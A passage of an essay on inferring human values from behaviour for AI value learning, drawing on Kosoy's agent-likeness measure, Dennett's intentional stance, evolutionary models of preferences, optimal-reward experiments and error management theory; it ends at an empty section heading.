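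The assumption sometimes picks out the wrong goal, because the more reliably a person fails at something, the less it looks like one of their goals. Suppose the man in the canteen takes cake at 20 lunches in a row. Someone who tossed a coin each day would match his record on cake about once in a million tries (1 in 2^20). He eats no salad, so every possible diner does at least as well on salad. If the two goals are equally simple, cake scores about a million times as high. A prior that favours simple policies narrows the gap, because "always take cake" is a short program, but cake still scores higher, even if he has been trying to eat salad for years.

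Kosoy doubts that human irrationality is a deep problem for this kind of theory. She argues that people tend to change a habit when they learn it is irrational, so it makes more sense to attribute the habit to limited information or computing power, or to noise, than to their preferences. This is a reasonable account of someone who has misjudged a probability, but it is less convincing for someone who keeps overeating despite knowing that they eat too much.

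### The sound of a heart

Tightly linked effects cause a different kind of error. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound as a by-product. The numbers below are invented, and the formula here compares the heart with random structures instead of random policies.

| Candidate goal | Bits to describe it | Random structures that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump blood | 20 | 1 in 2^30 | 2^10 = 1,024 |
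| Make a thumping sound, if many things thump as well | 15 | 1 in 2^12 | 2^(−3) = 1/8 |
| Make a thumping sound, if almost only good pumps thump as well | 15 | 1 in 2^30 | 2^15 = 32,768 |

If many structures can make the sound, pumping scores about 8,000 times higher than the sound. If the sound is so closely tied to pumping that equally few structures can make it, both goals have the same denominator, and the sound scores 32 times higher because its description is five bits shorter.

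The link doesn't even have to be perfect. Let q be the share of random structures that do at least as well. A by-product b beats the real function f whenever

K(f) − K(b) > log₂(q_b / q_f)

The left side is the number of bits saved by describing the by-product instead of the function, and the right side measures how much easier the by-product is to achieve. If describing the heart's sound instead of its pumping saves five bits, the sound ranks above pumping as the inferred goal when fewer than 32 random structures match the heart's sound for every one that matches its pumping.

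The row that describes real hearts depends on which random structures we include in the comparison. If we include every physical object, thumping is easy to achieve, since drums do it too. If we include only organs that an animal embryo could grow, perhaps nearly everything that thumps like a heart also pumps like one. The choice of set can therefore reverse the answer, and the formula doesn't determine which set to use.

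A biologist would decide whether the heart is for pumping or thumping by looking at its history. Animals would have survived with a silent heart that pumped well but not with a noisy one that moved no blood, so the sound counts as a by-product. The formula ignores this history because its only inputs are what the structure does now and how many others would do as well. It could give the wrong answer in the same way about a taste for river views, if that taste is a by-product of something else. Such a mistake could do harm, since a machine that treated thumping as the heart's purpose might replace the heart with a device that makes the sound but pumps no blood.

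### Turning scores into a machine's goals

Kosoy intended her measure as part of a full design for a safe AI. She first called the design PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. In the original version, the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it works out which programs the universe is running, which of those are agents, and what their utility functions are. It then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.

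The AI next has to classify these precursors. It discards any hypothesis that contains a hostile precursor, since that hypothesis may describe a simulation built to mislead the AI. From the remaining hypotheses, it picks out the humans and pursues a combination of their utility functions. Natural selection also had to happen for the AI to exist, so if selection scored as an agent that pursues fitness, the AI would have to recognize it and exclude it during classification.

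The 2023 version simplifies this by having the AI serve one user. The AI can identify the user because the two affect each other so directly, with the user reading what the AI writes and the AI watching how the user responds. It infers the user's goals only from the time before it began influencing the user, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

This design needs accurate utility functions for imperfect people. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that we can presumably infer a utility function perfectly only in the limit where the agent-likeness measure becomes infinite. But an agent at that limit already acts optimally and needs no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the machine an advantage over the person, such as more actions and observations or, preferably,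 more computing power. That would help the machine achieve the goals it inferred, but it wouldn't make the inference more accurate.

Even for ideal agents, no one has proved that the answer is unique. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, then near any given history the two differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version may be true.

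The underlying theory also restricted what an agent could want. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the theory's agents can only be happier when more programs run. Filan gave the example of two programs, one a happy man and the other a person who wishes they didn't exist. Most people would welcome the first and object to the second, but such an agent can't do both. Kosoy called the restriction the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offered only speculative explanations for it, but a note she added later reports a solution that seems satisfactory.

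### Dennett's defence of assuming good design

Oesterheld takes the assumption that an agent is good at achieving its goals from Dennett's intentional stance, which Dennett defended by comparing it with adaptationism. Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983) addresses ethologists, who study animal behaviour. They wanted to describe what animals know and want without returning to behaviourism, which avoided talk of minds, or committing themselves too early to a theory of how animals process information.

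Dennett offered the intentional stance as an interim method and illustrated it with vervet monkeys, whose calls appear to communicate something. An observer assumes that a monkey acts sensibly given its beliefs and desires, then works out which ones would make its call sensible. The observer can then test these guesses by predicting what the monkey will do in other situations.

An adaptationist studies a beak in much the same way, by assuming it is well designed and asking what job it would be good at. Gould and Lewontin attacked this habit as the "Panglossian paradigm", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Dennett accepted that the case for one method is tied to the case for the other, and he defended both. He compared Gould and Lewontin's arguments with those of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner against explaining behaviour by mental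 states. He thought both sets of arguments identify real dangers in using the methods carelessly, but that neither is a fundamental objection. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, he goes further and treats the interpretation of texts, people, artefacts and organisms as a single exercise.

Dennett's defence works well for scientists. If an ethologist wrongly assumes that a call is sensible, she loses some time, and the monkey's later behaviour may reveal the mistake. Using the assumption this way is what Godfrey-Smith calls methodological adaptationism. But if a machine acts on the same assumption, the assumption has to be true most of the time, and Dennett's argument doesn't show that it is.

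If the two methods are as closely related as he says, they should go wrong in related ways. An adaptationist who looks only for good design will mistake some by-products for adaptations, as happened when the formula was applied to the heart's sound. Someone interpreting people's behavior can likewise mistake something a person does incidentally for one of their goals.

Critics have also challenged Dennett's account of artefacts, drawing on psychology and archaeology to argue that people rely heavily on what the maker intended, not just on what an object does best. An old flat iron may work better as a doorstop than it ever did as an iron, but we still call it an iron. Natural selection has no intentions, so the nearest equivalent for organisms is the history of which effects were selected for.

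### Changing what actions do

A good fit can also be an accident. Suppose a pebble happens to seal the neck of a bottle perfectly. Very few random pebbles would do as well, and the goal "seal this bottle" may have a short enough description for the pebble to score highly. But if somebody widened the neck, the pebble would not change to fit it.

Kenton and colleagues base a definition of agency on this difference in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They count a system as an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world in a different way. A pebble fails this test, but a mouse that runs left to reach cheese passes if it would learn to run right when running left no longer led to the cheese.

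*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also uses the example of a mouse and cheese, but measures goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its causal model has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer picks the mouse's movement as the decision and getting the cheese as the possible target. The observer then works out how the mouse would move if it were optimizing for that target, and measures how well this predicts the mouse's actual movement.

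A causal test can separate effects that always occur together in ordinary life. In the commuter's case, the city could replace the motorway's high bridge with a tunnel. If she then switched to the motorway, the bridge had probably kept her away. If instead the city built a wall that hid the river, and she switched, the view had probably drawn her to the river road. If she kept to the river road through both changes, habit would be a more likely explanation. Counting how many random drivers would match her record can't distinguish these possibilities while the bridge, the view and the route stay the same.

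We can't tell from these tests whether she endorses her motives. If she switches when the tunnel opens, the reason might be a phobia she would gladly lose. The cake-eater would probably stop taking cake if the canteen made it without anything sweet, whether he wants the sweetness or can't resist it. The policy π also includes what people would do under changed conditions, and Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the observer already knew all of π.

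The result also depends on what we count as the system. A single heart wouldn't turn into a different organ if pumping stopped being useful. But if pumping blood had never helped animals survive, their descendants wouldn't have hearts like ours. The lineage as a whole therefore passes the test for pumping but not for thumping, a distinction the scoring formula missed. This counterfactual is about the process that produced the organ, so an individual's policy doesn't contain it. Nobody can rerun evolution to check it, although biologists have statistical tests for whether selection optimized a trait.

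For the cake-eater, the two versions of the test can give opposite results. If the canteen replaced the sugar with a calorie-free sweetener that tasted the same, he might keep eating the cake just as happily. But a lineage that had lived on such cake would have died out.

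## Why natural selection gives people motives other than reproduction

A man who enjoys a cake with no calories as much as a real one wants something other than what kept his ancestors alive. Economists who study how preferences evolve argue that selection produced such motives because people understand the world imperfectly. Someone who wanted only descendants, and treated food, warmth and company as means to them, would leave the most descendants only if he understood the world perfectly. Anyone who understands it less well leaves more descendants if he wants food for its own sake.

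### Why a taste for food pays

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows this with a model of a single decision. A forager can accept or reject an option, such as a meal near a jealous rival. She survives to reproduce with probability p if she accepts and probability q if she rejects. She sees only a noisy signal of each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and δ her estimate of it.

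Utility does the same job here as reward. The forager gets a utility of 1 from surviving to reproduce, 0 from failing to, and y from the act of eating. She therefore eats whenever

y + δ > 0

If y is zero, she eats only when she believes that eating will help her reproduce. Foragers inherit different values of y, and those whose value gives the best chance of success come to dominate the population. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this best value satisfies

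E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The forager is undecided exactly when δ = −y. The equation requires eating and not eating to be equally good on average in those cases. If eating were better on average, a forager who liked food slightly more would do better, so selection would push y up. A taste of zero is best only if foragers who think the two options are equally good are right on average.

In one example, a forager's chance of success is p if she eats and q if she takes the other option. She observes p perfectly, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The value of q is always 1/3, but her signal of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. When she thinks the options are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6. The best strength for her taste for food, y, is 1/3. Her chance of success is 50% without the taste, about 52.5% with the best taste, and about 55.6% if she knows q. The best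 taste therefore recovers a little under half of the chance of success she loses by not knowing q.

Selection could in principle have supplied the missing knowledge instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is far harder. A small mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, and it will spread if eating more carrots leads to more descendants, however complicated the causal route. Evolving an inborn understanding of vitamin A would take trial and error over vastly more possibilities.

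Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that someone who valued only descendants would also have trouble learning from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels summarize his point as a small-sample problem. People have to learn which local foods are good for them, and someone who valued only descendants would have too little evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one diet gives a woman a 20% chance each year of having a child who survives, and another gives her 22%. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 6,500 years on each diet to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If she also values being well fed, every meal gives her some evidence about which foods are good for her.

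In these models, a strong urge can mean either that an action was valuable to ancestors or that they judged it badly, so the strength of an urge is a poor guide to how much the action mattered. The taste y corrects an error of judgement, so even a valuable action needs no utility of its own if people already judge its results correctly and want them. Someone who wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. The urge to blink, however, becomes overwhelming within seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people rarely have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

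### Wanting the cake and wanting it gone

The same reasoning can explain why a person seems to want opposite things. Suppose a forager can judge well how dangerous today's hunt is, because she can observe the conditions. She is worse at judging whether it is safe to skip a meal, because famine can follow many years of plenty. No single taste for steak suits both decisions, because a taste strong enough to make her eat the steak in front of her would also make her go on hunts she rightly thinks too dangerous.

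Samuelson and Swinkels show that a person does better if an uneaten steak within reach makes her feel worse. Her beliefs then have more influence over whether she hunts and less over whether she eats. They call this choice-set dependence because the value of one option depends on which others are present. In their everyday example, the best outcome before dinner is to have no cashews in sight, the next best is to eat them, and the worst is to look at them without eating.

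This ranking would explain why the man in the canteen always takes cake but once asked the canteen to stop selling it. His preferences would be consistent, but a machine that watched only his lunches would bring him cake when he would rather it kept cake out of sight. Samuelson and Swinkels say such conflict could arise without an evolutionary error or a difference between modern and ancestral conditions. But their model shows only that the arrangement could be advantageous, not that human temptation evolved this way.

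### Combining old and new information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe selection as a designer who picks each individual's utility function, a metaphor for the long-run result of trial and error. The best action depends on two kinds of information. A species' history carries information about things that stay the same, such as the energy in fatty food, and the individual has local information, such as where the prey is today.

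If people were born with all the relevant historical information, they could do perfectly well by wanting only offspring. But nobody is born knowing that children do better when their parents' immune systems are compatible. Instead, people with compatible immune systems appear to smell good to each other. At the opposite extreme, a utility function could reward exactly the right act in every possible situation, which would turn people into automata following an immense list of rules. Rayo and Robson look for something in between, and prove that under certain conditions this simple form is enough:

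U = y + α(x, s)

Here y is the quality-adjusted number of offspring, x is the action, and s is the historical information. The term α is a bonus or penalty for the action itself. If an individual underrates how much another helping of food adds to her fitness, the bonus for that helping makes up the difference. With the right α, she acts exactly as she would if she had both kinds of information and wanted only offspring.

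This result is a problem for value learning because a well-informed person who wants only offspring and a less informed person who also wants food would behave identically in the conditions that shaped them. Both descriptions are psychologically believable, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs of planner and reward. The two people would behave differently only if conditions changed. For example, if both were convinced that a meal would do nothing for their fertility or their children, the person who wants only offspring would lose interest in it, while the other might still enjoy it. Rayo and Robson point out that birth rates fell as incomes rose, which they take as strong evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things.

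### The happiness people expect and the happiness they get

So far, we have assumed that each person has one utility function, which both guides their choices and measures how satisfied they are with the results. But the utility that guides a choice, which psychologists call "decision utility", can differ from the utility a person gets from the outcome, called "experienced utility". For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mostly because of the weather, but the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found in 1998 that Californians are no happier than anyone else.

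Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that selection could favour a gap between decision utility and experienced utility. They assume that utility depends on physical processes in the brain, so it has a lowest and a highest value, here 0 and 1, and that people can't reliably distinguish two options whose utilities are almost equal. A person then chooses best if utility rises steeply over the outcomes they are likely to face and is flat elsewhere. In the extreme case, utility is a step function, equal to 0 for every outcome below a threshold and 1 for every outcome above it.

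Suppose a woman first chooses where to live and then how to spend her time there. In the simplest version of the model, her total fitness is

z = (1 + γ)(f₁ + s₁) + f₂ + s₂

The terms f₁ and f₂ are the expected contributions of her two choices, s₁ and s₂ are good or bad luck at each stage, and γ is how much of the first stage's result carries over into the second. While she is deciding where to live, the threshold is the total she would reach with the best choices and average luck. After the move, it becomes the total she can now expect, given how the move turned out. If she chooses well, her experienced utility is 1 when s₂ is positive and 0 when it is negative, however well the move went.

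Suppose, using invented numbers, that the move adds ten units more to her fitness than she could have expected, and bad weather then takes away one. Before moving, she would have given this outcome a utility of 1, but when she lives through it, her utility is 0.

This works only if she doesn't foresee the shift. If she did, she would realize that she had an even chance of being happy wherever she lived, so she would have no reason to choose carefully. Selection would therefore favour people who choose by a utility they won't experience.

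IRL infers decision utility from choices, whereas surveys of life satisfaction aim to measure experienced utility. A learner that relied on the woman's choices would help her move to California, while one that relied on her later reports might conclude that the move hardly matters. The model may explain why people have both utilities, but it doesn't determine which one a machine should serve. Robson and Samuelson raise that question but don't answer it, because their aim is to explain why the two utilities differ.

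### The best reward for a limited learner

Computer scientists have tested related ideas by giving simulated learners different reward functions and counting how well they do. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this the search for an optimal reward:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

A learner with reward function r lives in an environment drawn at random from some set and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A separate fitness function F, which the learner never sees, scores the history h of its life. The reward function with the highest average fitness score is r*.

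Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change from one life to the next. Eating stops hunger for one step, and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the learner can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

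The best reward function gave −0.05 when the learner was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04 during hunger. When the learner had just eaten, the reward was 1.0 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some learners with other reward functions avoided thirst more successfully but ate too little.

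In a second world, food was inside boxes that the learner had to open, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave the learner a reason to open them, so it spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. Someone who watched only that half, and knew that fitness meant eating, might easily dismiss the play as noise, even though the reward function favoured it.

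These winners are the best only among the candidates tried. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved programs that compute rewards in the hungry-thirsty world and found one that did better than the best of the 3,240 candidates. A reward that could also depend on the learner's position did slightly better still.

### How limits change the best motive

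Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the learner's limits directly. In their simulation, a bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs to look eight steps ahead to reach the worm. Sorg and colleagues rewarded the bird for eating and also allowed a bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently.

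When the bird couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward function. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, a reward only for eating was best. With planning between these extremes, the bonus helped, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning. This fits Samuelson and Swinkels's result that wanting only descendants is best for a person who understands the world perfectly.

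Other limits produced different motives. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that couldn't see the worm until it reached it. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck because its model of the world led it to expect food where it had eaten before. In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the bird could see the worm but couldn't tell two dark squares apart. In a third, a fan blew the bird back in a way its model couldn't represent. In all three worlds, fitness was the number of worms eaten.

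| The bird's limit | What the best reward favours besides eating | Worms per 10,000 steps, moving at random | Worms with a reward for eating only | Worms with the best reward found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm | Actions it hasn't taken recently | 61 | 1 | 409 |
| Can't tell two dark squares apart | Avoiding places where its predictions fail | 44 | 138 | 895 |
| Has no way to represent the wind | Avoiding places where its predictions fail | 18 | 335 | 806 |

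An onlooker might describe the bird that can't see the worm as curious, and the birds that avoid the dark or the wind as timid. The best reward for the curious bird gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. But the researchers chose which features a reward could include, and the search only set their weights. The experiments therefore show that such motives can raise fitness, but they don't show that selection would always produce them.

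### Letting rewards evolve

More recent simulations replace the search with births and deaths. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates animals that gain energy from food and lose it by moving. Those with more energy live longer and have more offspring. Each newborn inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, but has to learn how to behave from scratch.

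After 300 to 400 generations, nearly all the animals in five runs had a positive reward for food. Movement was slightly unpleasant in three runs, which saves energy, but strongly rewarding in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a love of movement helps newborns explore before they have learned to find food. All five runs had the same rules and began with rewards close to zero, so the difference in movement rewards came from chance.

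Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators. Each prey animal's reward function now included one weight for seeing predators and another for seeing other prey. Fear, meaning a negative weight for seeing predators, often evolved. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strong attraction to each other. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced avoiding predators individually.

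Both kinds of prey could live side by side. About halfway through one run, the population split into two lineages. One stayed in larger groups and mostly had a positive weight for predators. The other, which later became the more numerous, was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. Fear also depended on the kind of danger. It grew stronger when predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, but prey didn't evolve a fear of stationary pits, although falling into one took away a large part of an animal's energy.

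### What knowing fitness tells a value learner

An observer who knows only the fitness function F has to average over everything else that shaped the reward function R:

P(R|F) = Σ P(R|F, A, E) P(A, E)

The sum runs over possible learners A and environments E. Even when both are fixed, as in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, R can still vary by chance. Some motives are easier to infer from F than others. In those simulations, an observer would have been right to expect the animals to like food, but could not have worked out from fitness alone whether they liked moving or feared predators.

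A value learner faces a further problem, because A includes the individual's limits: how far ahead they can plan, what they can perceive, and which mistakes they make. These limits make up much of the planner, which behaviour alone couldn't identify. To predict an evolved goal, the learner needs a theory of the mistakes that the goal compensates for, so it needs this theory before it can use evolutionary history to help separate goals from mistakes. It would also need the theory to describe ancestors in their own conditions.

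Researchers can also argue in the other direction, from an independently measured limit to a motive. If experiments showed that people systematically underestimate a certain danger, the models would lead us to expect people to fear it more than their beliefs justify. That would be some evidence that the fear is a motive in its own right. The evidence would be weaker if the danger was rare in the ancestral environment, or if ancestors judged it better than people do now.

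### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides call organisms with motives other than reproduction "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. A person acts on hunger, fear and affection without calculating fitness.

A thought experiment supports the negative half of this claim. Suppose someone offered to replace the commuter's pleasure in the river with a device that did more for her fitness. A fitness-maximizer would accept. She would probably refuse, and not because she expected the pleasure to give her more descendants. Similarly, most parents would go on loving a child who somehow no longer carried any of their genes, even though the child would then do nothing for their genetic fitness.

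People care a great deal about having and raising children, and they have multiplied across the planet, so their motives must be related to fitness. We would expect this of motives that selection shaped, even if nobody pursued fitness itself. Our ancestors could want children, whom they could see and hold. They had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't differ in how much they wanted it, and selection couldn't favor those who wanted it more.

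The word "executer" can also mislead by suggesting a fixed routine. The learners in the hungry-thirsty world inherited a dislike of thirst but had to discover where the water was, and they would have found a new route if someone had moved a wall. Their inherited reward gave them a goal that they pursued flexibly, so a value learner shouldn't treat everything that evolved as a reflex.

A more basic objection is that fitness-maximizing is a poor description of selection itself. A breeder who keeps the cows that give the most milk is selecting for milk, not fitness, even though those cows have the most calves and so the highest fitness. Fitness measures how strongly the breeder selects for milk. Natural selection has no breeder, and the traits it favours change. Dark peppered moths did better than pale ones on trees blackened by soot, and pale moths did better again once the air was cleaner.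 On this view, it makes little sense to ask why people fail to pursue evolution's goal, because there was never one constant goal. Selection favoured many traits, each for a time, and these included many of the motives people still have.

Selection has no target, as the objection says, but the models above only need types with higher expected fitness to become more common until the best available type dominates. That can fail when a type's success depends on how common the others are. A plant that grows tall gains by shading its neighbours, but once all of them are tall, each spends energy on its trunk and may leave fewer seeds than when all were short. Robson and Samuelson explicitly assume that fitness doesn't depend on the mix of types, as do Samuelson and Swinkels. That assumption may well have been false for human motives such as status, trust and aggression, whose payoffs vary with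 what other people are like. There may be no single best reward function to calculate for these motives, and a population could keep several, as the simulated prey did.

### Whether brains make history redundant

Another challenge accepts all this and denies that history matters. Selection acts on genes, which help to build a brain's reward circuitry and its ways of learning. These, together with a person's surroundings and experiences, produce what the person wants. Someone who knew the circuitry, the learning process and the upbringing completely would therefore gain nothing by also learning how they evolved. Statisticians say that the nearer causes "screen off" the more distant one:

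P(values | circuitry, learning, upbringing, evolution) = P(values | circuitry, learning, upbringing)

The nearer causes are also more practical to study. Researchers can observe and run experiments with billions of people who are learning what to value now, in different surroundings, whereas the human species evolved once, under conditions that are hard to reconstruct. A researcher who wanted to know why the commuter likes the river would probably learn more by asking about her childhood than by studying human evolution in the Pleistocene.

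The equation is hard to dispute as a statement about complete knowledge, but nobody has a complete description of any person's reward circuitry. Where neuroscience has gaps, evolutionary history can make some hypotheses about the circuitry more likely than others. Similarly, a doctor asks about a family's medical history when a patient hasn't been tested for the gene behind an inherited disease, even though the doctor may learn nothing more about that gene from the history once the patient has been tested.

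How much knowledge of ancestral conditions helps depends on how reliably a given history leads to a given motive. The simulations suggest that this varies widely. If neuroscientists found an unfamiliar circuit, such knowledge would make it reasonable to guess that the circuit rewards some kind of food, but guessing that it rewards movement would be much riskier. Even a complete map of the brain would not show which circuits a machine should serve. The woman who moved to California, for example, would have one that predicted happiness and another that registered how she felt.

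## Treating biases as solutions to ancestral problems

A value learner that uses evolutionary history needs a theory of the mistakes people make. One proposal derives this theory from evolution too, by treating a bias as what a mind with limited time and brainpower should do in the conditions in which it evolved. An engineer could then calculate the planner, the process that turns a person's values into actions, instead of guessing it.

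Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea and reject it. They write that, in theory, it could redefine many biases as optimal in some range of ancestral environments, and so supply the prior over planners that behaviour does not provide. They reject it because it would be very hard to carry out, and because it works only if what people want roughly matches what evolution favoured, which they are sure it does not.

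This objection is strong against calculating a complete planner but weaker against calculating a partial one. To calculate a complete planner, an engineer would need to know which situations ancestors met, how often they met them, and which computations their brains could run. Explaining why people jump at sticks may require only a rough idea of how harmful snakebites were.

The other objection matters more for some decisions than for others. Running from a snake serves both a person's wish to stay alive and the goal of leaving more descendants, so confusing the two does little harm. In other decisions, what the person wants differs from what raises fitness. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the woman who moves to California fails to foresee how soon she will take it for granted, and selection favours that failure because it makes her choose carefully. An engineer who assumed that her planner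 was built to make her happy could not explain the failure. Replacing fitness with the person's own reward function doesn't rescue the proposal either, because selection favoured planners that served people's wants only where doing so raised fitness.

### Why most alarms should be false

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because one that missed a fire would be far worse. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, including pain, vomiting, coughing and anxiety. These responses usually do little harm compared with what they prevent, so a well-regulated defence will often respond when there is no threat.

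Suppose, with invented numbers, that fleeing from nothing costs 1 and failing to flee from a real danger costs 1,000. If the chance of danger is p, staying put costs 1,000p on average and fleeing costs 1 − p. Fleeing pays whenever

1,000p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/1,001

Nesse's rule differs slightly because it also counts the loss from fleeing when the danger is real, so with these numbers it gives 1/1,000. In his example, a person loses 10,000 calories in a lion attack and uses 100 running away, so it is worth running from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Even with a normally working alarm system, someone who runs from noises right at that threshold will run when there is no lion 99 times in 100.

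Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this kind of argument to judgements about other people. Error management theory holds that if one type of error was regularly more harmful than its opposite over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful error. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply the theory to many biases and illustrate it with a snake in the grass. They assume that there are nine sticks for every snake, that jumping away from a stick does 1 unit of harm, and that failing to notice a snake does up to 50. If it does 50, a person should jump whenever the odds of a snake are better than 1 to 50. The odds start at 1 to 9, and a shape that is five times as typical of sticks as of snakes lowers them only to 1 to 45, so she should still jump.

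Several well-documented biases fit this pattern. People perceive approaching sounds as closer and faster than matched sounds moving away, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. A single bout of sickness can put someone off a food for years. Vampire bats, which drink only fresh blood and so have little need for such caution, don't form these aversions.

Haselton and Nettle suggest that an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then deserted her than by doubting one who would have stayed, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment. Ancestral men lost more by missing a sexual opportunity than by courting a woman who wasn't interested, so men should tend to overestimate women's interest.

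### What running away reveals

A man who runs from a rustle in the grass may think the chance of danger is only 1%, and run because staying could get him killed. An observer who assumes that running needlessly is as bad as staying when there is danger will instead conclude that he thinks danger is more likely than not, or that he enjoys running.

If M is the cost to him of a missed danger and A is the cost of a false alarm, he runs when

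p/(1 − p) × M/A > 1

The first term is the odds of danger as he sees them, and the second is how much worse he thinks it is to miss a danger. Running shows only that their product is above one. These invented figures all give the same product:

| Reading | Odds of danger, as he sees them | Cost of a missed danger relative to a false alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He judges the odds accurately and dreads lions | 1 to 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
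| He is somewhat alarmist and somewhat cautious | 1 to 1 | 10 | 10 |
| He is convinced that a lion is there | 10 to 1 | 1 | 10 |

A taste for running would also explain his behaviour. If he put the odds at 1 to 100 and thought both errors equally bad, he would run as long as the pleasure of running was worth at least about 98% of the harm of a false alarm. A machine built to help him would have to identify the right explanation. If he is convinced that a lion is there, it should tell him the true odds. If he dreads lions and judges the odds correctly, he has made no mistake, and if he likes running, he might want someone to run with.

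McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, prove a more general version of this result. Their decision-maker also has a belief about whether one error is costlier than the other in the present situation. Raising any one of the three quantities makes the person avoid the costlier error more often, and a large enough rise in one can outweigh a fall in the others. Infinitely many combinations therefore produce the same bias, and McKay and Efferson call inferences from behaviour to thought "radically underdetermined".

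An experimenter can try to separate people's beliefs from the costs of their errors by fixing those costs. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett paid people the same amount for each correct guess about whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit or a miss. Neither error was worse than the other, so anyone who guessed "hit" should have thought a hit at least as likely as a miss. People guessed as if hits came in streaks, although the sequence was like a series of coin tosses. McKay and Efferson point out that every guessing strategy earns the same on average in such a sequence, so people who knew there were no streaks lost nothing by guessing as if there were. A better experiment would make accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices. It would still rely on an assumption about participants' goals, that they care about the payment and little else.

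### A false belief or a strong aversion

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. McKay and Efferson object that this definition merges belief with behavior, which the theory needs to keep apart. They imagine a man who knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, and who thinks an approach is worthwhile if the chance is at least 1%. He approaches every woman he meets, and 98% of them turn him down. He behaves as if he were wildly overconfident, even though he has estimated his chances correctly.

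Expected utility theory, the standard account in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, already predicts this behaviour. People generally do best to believe what the evidence supports and then act cautiously on those beliefs. Error management theory can explain why selection would favour false beliefs only if it also assumes that something prevented people from forming accurate ones. For example, the necessary brain circuitry might have required too many resources. Johnson and colleagues (2013) later built this condition into the theory, describing biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints.

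The definition blurs the distinction between false beliefs and aversions, but a value learner has to tell them apart, because a false belief belongs in the planner and an aversion in the reward function. Evolutionary reasoning doesn't separate them, because ancestors who ran from the same rustles did equally well whether they overestimated the danger, dreaded it or just liked to run. Error management theory therefore predicts the running but not its cause.

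Experiments can sometimes show whether a bias lies in belief or in aversion. People who see pictures and receive electric shocks overestimate how often the shocks go with pictures of snakes, but not how often they go with pictures of damaged electrical outlets. This looks like a bias in belief. In another experiment, which Haselton and Nettle also describe, people watched an experimenter fill two containers from the same box of sugar, then preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". They can hardly have thought that one was poisonous, so this looks more like an aversion that persists despite an accurate belief.

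Both results fit error management theory equally well. The aversion to the sugar is harmless, and a machine could bring the other container. But people also keep their distance from someone with AIDS even when they understand that mere contact can't transmit it. The theory may explain why they do so, but whether a machine should help them keep that distance is a separate question.

### The price of thinking

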